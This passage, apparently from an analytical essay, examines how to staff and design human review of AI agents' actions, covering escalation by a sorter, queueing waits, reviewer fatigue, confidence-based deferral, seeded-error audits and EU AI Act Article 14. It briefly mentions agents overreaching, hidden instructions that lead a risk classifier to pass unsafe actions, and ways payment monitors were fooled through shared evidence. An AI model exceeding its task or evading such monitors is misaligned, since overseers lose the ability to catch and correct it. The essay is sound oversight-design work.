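If 1 action in 1,000 is faulty, nearly everything the sorter escalates will be sound. To keep escalations at 2% of all actions, a sorter that finds 90% of the faults can flag only 1.9% of the sound actions. Flagging 5% of the sound actions would raise the staff needed from 22 to 57.

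### Faults stopped

Suppose 200 of the day's 200,000 actions are faulty, and hurried reviewers who look at every action catch half of the faults, or 100. Suppose instead that the sorter escalates 90% of the faults, and reviewers with two minutes per action catch 80% of those. They catch 144, with about an eighth of the staff. Of the 56 faults that get through, the sorter failed to escalate 20 and the reviewers missed 36.

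All of these rates are assumptions. The next table varies two of them, and the baseline is the 100 faults that hurried review stops.

| Sorter finds | Reviewers catch 80% | Reviewers catch 60% | Reviewers catch 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of faults | 144 | 108 | 72 |
| 70% | 112 | 84 | 56 |
| 50% | 80 | 60 | 40 |

Hurried review of everything catches more faults than sorting followed by careful review when the hurried reviewers' detection rate is higher than the sorter's rate multiplied by the careful reviewers' rate. If hurried reviewers catch half the faults and careful ones catch 80% of those they are sent, hurried review catches more when the sorter finds less than 62.5%. If the sorter finds 90%, hurried review catches more when careful reviewers catch less than about 56%.

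That last threshold looks close to the detection rates of 39% to 60% in most of the experiments on AI agents, but people who catch only 50% of faults when they have several minutes are unlikely to catch 50% in 20 seconds. Anthropic's testers, who approved prompts while doing other work, refused 14% of the dangerous commands. If hurried reviewers did no better, they would stop 28 faults, and sorting would stop more even if careful reviewers caught only one in six.

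Sorting also makes faults more common among the actions people review. In this example, about 1 in 22 escalated actions is faulty, compared with 1 in 1,000 overall, and reviewers tend to miss a smaller share of faults when faults are more common. If reviewers spent two minutes on every action and still caught 80% of faults, which they probably wouldn't, they would stop 160 faults, 16 more than with sorting. This would require 1,089 more people.

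The case for sorting therefore depends mainly on how well the sorter works. Anthropic's classifier roughly matched the 90% assumed here on planted commands, but an earlier version did somewhat worse on real overreach. Even with a poor sorter, a company could do better than by glancing at every action. With 185 reviewers, it could spend two minutes each on one in six actions, so the sorter could raise many false alarms and still be useful.

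### Waiting for a reviewer

The formula gives the smallest staff that can finish the day's work, but a company that hired exactly that number would have long queues because actions arrive irregularly. Reviewers lose time when no actions arrive, and some actions have to wait when several arrive at once. A busy reviewer has little spare time to clear the backlog.

For one reviewer, with random arrivals and varying review times, a standard result from queueing theory is

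average wait = average review time × u ÷ (1 − u)

where u is the share of time the reviewer is busy. With two-minute reviews, the average wait is 8 minutes for a reviewer who is busy 80% of the time, 18 minutes at 90% and 38 minutes at 95%.

A team that shares one queue does much better, because an action waits only if every reviewer is busy. Suppose the 4,000 escalated actions arrive at random over the six hours the reviewers work. With 22 reviewers, the queue would keep growing all day. The waits below come from the Erlang C formula, which call centres use for staffing.

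| Reviewers | Share of time busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 23 | 97% | 126 seconds |
| 24 | 93% | 42 seconds |
| 25 | 89% | 20 seconds |
| 27 | 82% | 6 seconds |
| 30 | 74% | 1 second |

Adding a 24th reviewer cuts the average wait by two-thirds. The median turn in Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds, so a two-minute wait would be very noticeable.

Smaller teams need more idle time per reviewer to keep waits short. Six reviewers with a quarter of the work would be as busy as 24 reviewers with all of it, but the average wait for a review would be 217 seconds instead of 42. If agents also ran at night and the same 4,000 actions were spread evenly over 24 hours, keeping the wait near 40 seconds would require seven reviewers on duty at all times, or 28 people a day.

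These calculations assume steady traffic, and waits grow much longer during a surge. Suppose the number of escalations doubles for an hour while 25 reviewers are working. They can handle 750 actions and receive 1,333, so 583 are waiting at the end of the hour and the newest will wait 47 minutes. Once traffic returns to normal, the team can clear only 83 more actions an hour than arrive, so the backlog takes seven hours to clear. Thirty reviewers would clear their backlog from the same surge in less than two hours.

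Escalations may also surge just as faults become more common, because a new model or a broken tool can make many agents misbehave at once. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, lists as one concern that oversight could become saturated faster than people can intervene.

To keep up with the doubled traffic, 25 reviewers would have to cut their time per action from 120 seconds to 67. They could then miss many more faults, as radiologists did when they read CT scans at double speed. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, instead recommends setting a time limit on each request. When the time runs out, the request goes to a second reviewer or a manager, or the system falls back on a safe default, which typically means blocking the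 action. Blocking seems right for a payment or a deletion, but it can also do harm, for example if an agent has changed half the records in a database and can't change the rest.

A company can run fewer agents until its reviewers catch up. A hospital lacks this option because patients keep arriving when the radiologists are busy.

### When more escalation lets more through

A long queue can also wear reviewers down. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models a single reviewer who tires. Software gives each of 125 actions a risk score and escalates those above a threshold to the reviewer. The reviewer makes no mistakes up to a set number of reviews, called the capacity. After that, the chance of catching a dangerous action drops by two percentage points with each review until it reaches 20%.

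If the threshold for review is high, the software lets dangerous actions run without review. If it is low, the reviewer gets tired from checking harmless actions and later approves dangerous ones. A threshold somewhere between the two lets the fewest dangerous actions through.

| Capacity (reviews) | Best share to escalate | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through if everything goes to the reviewer |
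|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan assumed the fatigue curve and says the result follows from it. The actions were deliberately difficult, and Turan alone decided which ones counted as dangerous. The reviewers whose judgments the paper compares were AI personas rather than people. The best escalation rates in the table therefore don't show what rate a company should choose.

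The curve is probably more realistic for some jobs than others. A modelled reviewer with a capacity of 10 loses 80% of their detection rate by the fiftieth review. Anthropic's testers declined almost as steeply, though perhaps not from fatigue. Norwegian radiologists' estimated detection rate fell by only about four percentage points over a long batch. For reviewers like the radiologists, the benefit of escalating more would usually outweigh the fatigue.

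The model also has only one reviewer, who never recovers. Five reviewers with a capacity of 25 each could split the 125 actions evenly and would catch every dangerous one, even with everything escalated. With one reviewer, raising the capacity from 10 to 50 cuts the danger let through by 34 percentage points at the best escalation rate, while choosing the best rate over full escalation cuts it by only 13 to 17 points. On its own assumptions, the model supports hiring more reviewers at least as strongly as it supports escalating less.

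### The same accuracy, a third more review

How much a company must escalate also depends on whether the agent's mistakes are easy to pick out. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 AI systems on 750 audits of patient records. One question was whether a patient in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system gave a verdict and stated its confidence. Verdicts below a confidence threshold would go to a clinician, and the rest would stand.

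The reliability of the whole arrangement is

reliability = share accepted × accuracy of accepted verdicts + share reviewed × reviewers' success rate

Chatrath and colleagues at the AI company Scale AI set a target of 76% reliability. They chose each system's threshold on half of the cases and tested it on the other half. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%, but GPT-5.4 needed people to review 39.2% of cases, compared with 29.6% for Sonnet 5.

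Sonnet 5 needed less review because its stated confidence better predicted which verdicts were wrong. By the formula above, about 84% of its accepted verdicts were right, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five confidence levels, and the only threshold that met the requirements sent every case to a person.

No clinicians reviewed the cases. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that 90% of reviewed cases would end with the right verdict. Their results for other success rates show how much the findings depend on this assumption.

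| Assumed success rate of reviewers | Review needed, GPT-5.4 | Review needed, Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 68.8% | 41.6% |
| 85% | 49.9% | 29.6% |
| 90% | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| 95% | 29.3% | 25.6% |
| 100% | 27.2% | 25.6% |

If reviewers were perfect, GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 would need almost the same amount of review. The weaker the reviewers, the more it matters that the agent's confidence is informative. With 1,000 audits a day at 15 minutes each (an invented figure), GPT-5.4 would need 4 more reviewers than Sonnet 5 if the success rate were 90%, and 11 more if it were 80%.

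A 90% success rate would be hard to reach. Roughly half of the Sonnet 5 verdicts sent to review would already be right, so reviewers would have to correct about four in five of the wrong ones without changing any right ones to wrong. An 80% success rate would require them to correct about three in five, which is closer to the best results in the experiments on AI agents. Clinicians who investigate each case afresh might do better than people who only check an agent's work, but they would take longer.

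The percentages also overstate how much review a 76% target requires. Chatrath and colleagues added a safety margin when they chose thresholds, and the two systems reached an estimated 83% and 86%. Each system could use only the confidence levels it stated, so some overshot the target by more than others. Qwen 3.7 Plus had the same accuracy as MiniMax M3 and more informative confidence, but it needed 61.9% review compared with 33.9% for MiniMax M3, largely because it overshot the target by 11 points. A company should compare systems over a range of targets before choosing one.

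Reviewers also limit how reliable the system can be. If reviewers succeed 90% of the time, no threshold could bring any of these systems above 90%, and to reach 85%, every system needed people to review more than 90% of the cases.

Software can spare people some review by refusing the worst actions itself. Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, propose two thresholds, so that software accepts the clearest cases at one end, rejects the clearest at the other and sends people only those in between. In their simulations, widening the middle band eventually brought very little benefit.

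### Setting the pace

Radiologists' professional bodies have recommended how many scans to read an hour. According to Ivanovic and colleagues, British guidance from 2012 recommended up to six CT or MRI scans, or two if they were complex, and Japanese guidance from 2022 recommended up to four examinations.

Britain no longer has an hourly cap. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Radiology reporting figures for service planning 2022* (2022) replaced the 2012 guidance with averages for planning a department. In a four-hour session, a department can expect a radiologist to report 16 CT scans or 14 MRI scans of one body part, or 80 ordinary X-rays. The College says these figures should not serve as a minimum or maximum for individuals, and that using reporting figures to manage performance has been "unhelpful and often counterproductive".

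The CT and MRI figures come from the recorded reporting times of 187 radiologists in the East Midlands. They measure how fast radiologists work, not how fast they can work safely. The same records suggest that pay affects pace. Radiologists averaged 15 minutes on a one-part CT scan during normal hours, but 7 minutes when they read scans in their own time for a fee per scan. The fee-paid sessions contained only non-urgent scans and probably had fewer interruptions, so money may not explain the whole difference. The records don't show whether the faster reports had more errors.

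I know of no evidence for a particular cap on how fast people should review AI agents' actions, and the right cap would differ between a one-line file edit and a bank transfer. The experiment with CT scans and the higher error rates on busy neuroradiology shifts are still good reasons not to let the length of the queue determine how fast reviewers work. A company could test several speeds by planting errors in the queue, then use the slowest acceptable speed in the staffing formula.

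It would then have to keep hiring as the work grew. According to the Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025*, British demand for complex imaging rose by 9% in 2024–25 and the workforce by 4.3%. Unless something else changed, radiologists would have had about 4% less time for each scan. The number of actions agents take can grow much faster than that. If it rose by half and the company hired nobody, reviewers would have 80 seconds per action instead of 120, or the company would have to cut the share of actions it escalates by a third.

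Some evidence supports letting reviewers choose when to take breaks. English mammography experts and airport screeners who could choose their own breaks kept performing well, though neither study shows that the choice itself improved accuracy. If breaks cut productive time from six hours to five, the company needs 27 reviewers instead of 22. It should plan for the extra reviewers, because reviewers who have to make up the lost time will spend less time checking each action.

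### Choosing what to review

AWS recommends letting agents read data without approval, sending low-risk changes to one reviewer, and requiring stricter approval for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. AWS gives no measurements of how well this works. The closest evidence that such sorting can work is the Swedish screening trial, in which software decided whether one or two radiologists read each scan.

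AWS's starting point could also be expensive. If a fifth of the 200,000 actions were low-risk changes, reviewing each for two minutes would take 222 people. A company that can reliably undo such changes might do better to let most of them run without review and concentrate on actions it can't undo. At Anthropic's estimate of 0.8%, 1,600 actions a day would be irreversible, and 22 reviewers could spend five minutes on each.

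Giving two minutes to the riskiest 2% takes the same number of people. The better use of their time depends on which actions cause the harm. A leaked password can do lasting damage even though the step that exposed it was only a file read, so reversibility can't be the only test. But fixed rules can often determine whether an action is reversible. AWS warns against leaving risk classification to a language model that reads the same untrusted content as the agent, because hidden instructions in that content could cause the model to classify an unsafe action as safe.

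AWS also advises showing reviewers the proposed action, the relevant data, the possible consequences and the agent's reasoning. Reviewers need the data and the consequences, but the reasoning can mislead them, so it is probably best to show it only after they have recorded a first judgment.

Some faults will always be among the actions nobody reviews. In the running example, the 196,000 unescalated actions contain 20 faults. A company could audit a random sample, but a sample of 3,000 would take 17 reviewers a full day and contain 0.3 faults on average. Even if the auditors made no mistakes and found nothing wrong, there could be as many as 196 faults a day among the unescalated actions. An audit of this size can reveal that the sorter has stopped working, but it can't measure how many faults a good sorter misses.

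Real auditors make mistakes too. If they wrongly flag 2% of sound actions, the sample will produce about 60 false alarms. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) explains that one judgment per item generally can't establish the true accuracy when the reviewers' reliability is unknown. A company can correct for their errors if it has estimated their detection and false alarm rates, or it can have experts settle the flagged cases. For faults this rare, expert decisions are the only realistic choice, because a small error in the estimated false alarm rate would change the estimated number of faults by more than the number of real ones.

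Small random audits are still worth doing, since they can turn up kinds of fault nobody thought to look for. Auditors should read whole runs where possible. Wang and colleagues found that in 88% of failed runs whose record contained evidence against the mistake, no agent acted on that evidence. A reviewer who sees one action at a time would probably miss it too.

### A second reviewer, or more escalation?

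Having a second person review each of the 4,000 escalated actions without seeing the first decision would take another 22 reviewers. The first reviewers missed 36 faults. If the second reviewers catch half of those, the number of faults caught rises from 144 to 162.

The company could instead use the extra staff to escalate 4% of actions and have each one reviewed once. Under the bell-curve assumptions used earlier for mammography, the sorter would find about 94% of the faults instead of 90%, and reviewers would stop about 151 of them. Adding a second reviewer is the better choice if they catch at least a fifth of the faults the first one missed.

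In breast screening, second readers caught between a third and almost three-fifths of the cancers that first readers had missed. But when Anthropic combined people with its classifier, they caught only 5% of the commands the classifier had let through. An employer can measure how much a second reviewer adds by giving both reviewers the same seeded errors.

The two reviewers will miss fewer of the same errors if they look at different evidence. One could compare the action with the user's request while the other checks what the action would change. Wang and colleagues cite a study of monitors that approved payments, in which every reliable way of fooling the monitors exploited a source of evidence they shared. At the same level of safety, a rule that counted independent sources blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best rule that counted the monitors' votes blocked 7.4%.

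Having a second person review every action doubles the cost of review. A second reviewer makes most sense for irreversible actions where a mistake would be serious. For those, a company could require both reviewers to approve before the action runs.

### How many seeded errors?

Almost every number a company needs for these decisions is a detection rate, and seeded errors are the most direct way to measure one. The number required is

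seeds = 1.96² × d × (1 − d) ÷ e²

where d is the expected detection rate, e is the margin of error and 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. Estimating a rate of about 80% to within five percentage points takes 246 seeds.

A reviewer who spends two minutes on each action handles 180 a day. If 2.9% of those actions were seeds, as at the airport described earlier, the reviewer would see about five seeds a day and need 47 working days to reach 246. A team of 22 would need just over two days. A company could therefore check the team's average after every new model release, but it shouldn't rank individuals on a week's results, for much the same reason that weekly accuracy scores were unfair to moderators.

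Comparisons need more seeds than a single estimate does. A company comparing two review speeds, or two displays, would need about 1,100 seeds for each one to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between detection rates of 75% and 80%. It also needs enough seeds of each important kind of fault, because a good average can hide a kind that reviewers almost never catch.

A command seeded into an AI agent's work, such as one to delete a database, must not run if the reviewer approves it. It also has to fit the user's request and the agent's earlier steps, or it will stand out. Some of the best seeds may be real mistakes that reviewers missed and someone found later.

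A company can test the sorter on thousands of known faults without using a reviewer's time. It should probably start with this test, because so much depends on the sorter in the running example.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when something goes wrong, interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system. Article 14 also specifically mentions the need to stay aware of automation bias. Another part of the Act requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

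These rules do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published nine days earlier, postponed them. Under the amended timetable in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, Article 14 applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as screening job applicants and assessing people's creditworthiness. It applies from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as many medical devices. An agent that only writes code or books travel will usually fall outside both groups.

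Article 14 sets no maximum pace, minimum detection rate or ratio of reviewers to actions. A company could give its overseers a stop button and a course on automation bias, then send them an action to review every 20 seconds. That would be hard to call effective oversight if they caught one in seven errors planted as a test, but Article 14 doesn't require anyone to run such a test.

The EU AI Act sets a minimum number of reviewers for one use of AI. When a high-risk system identifies someone remotely from their face or another physical feature, at least two competent people must separately verify the match before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for police, migration, border control and asylum work where they consider it disproportionate.
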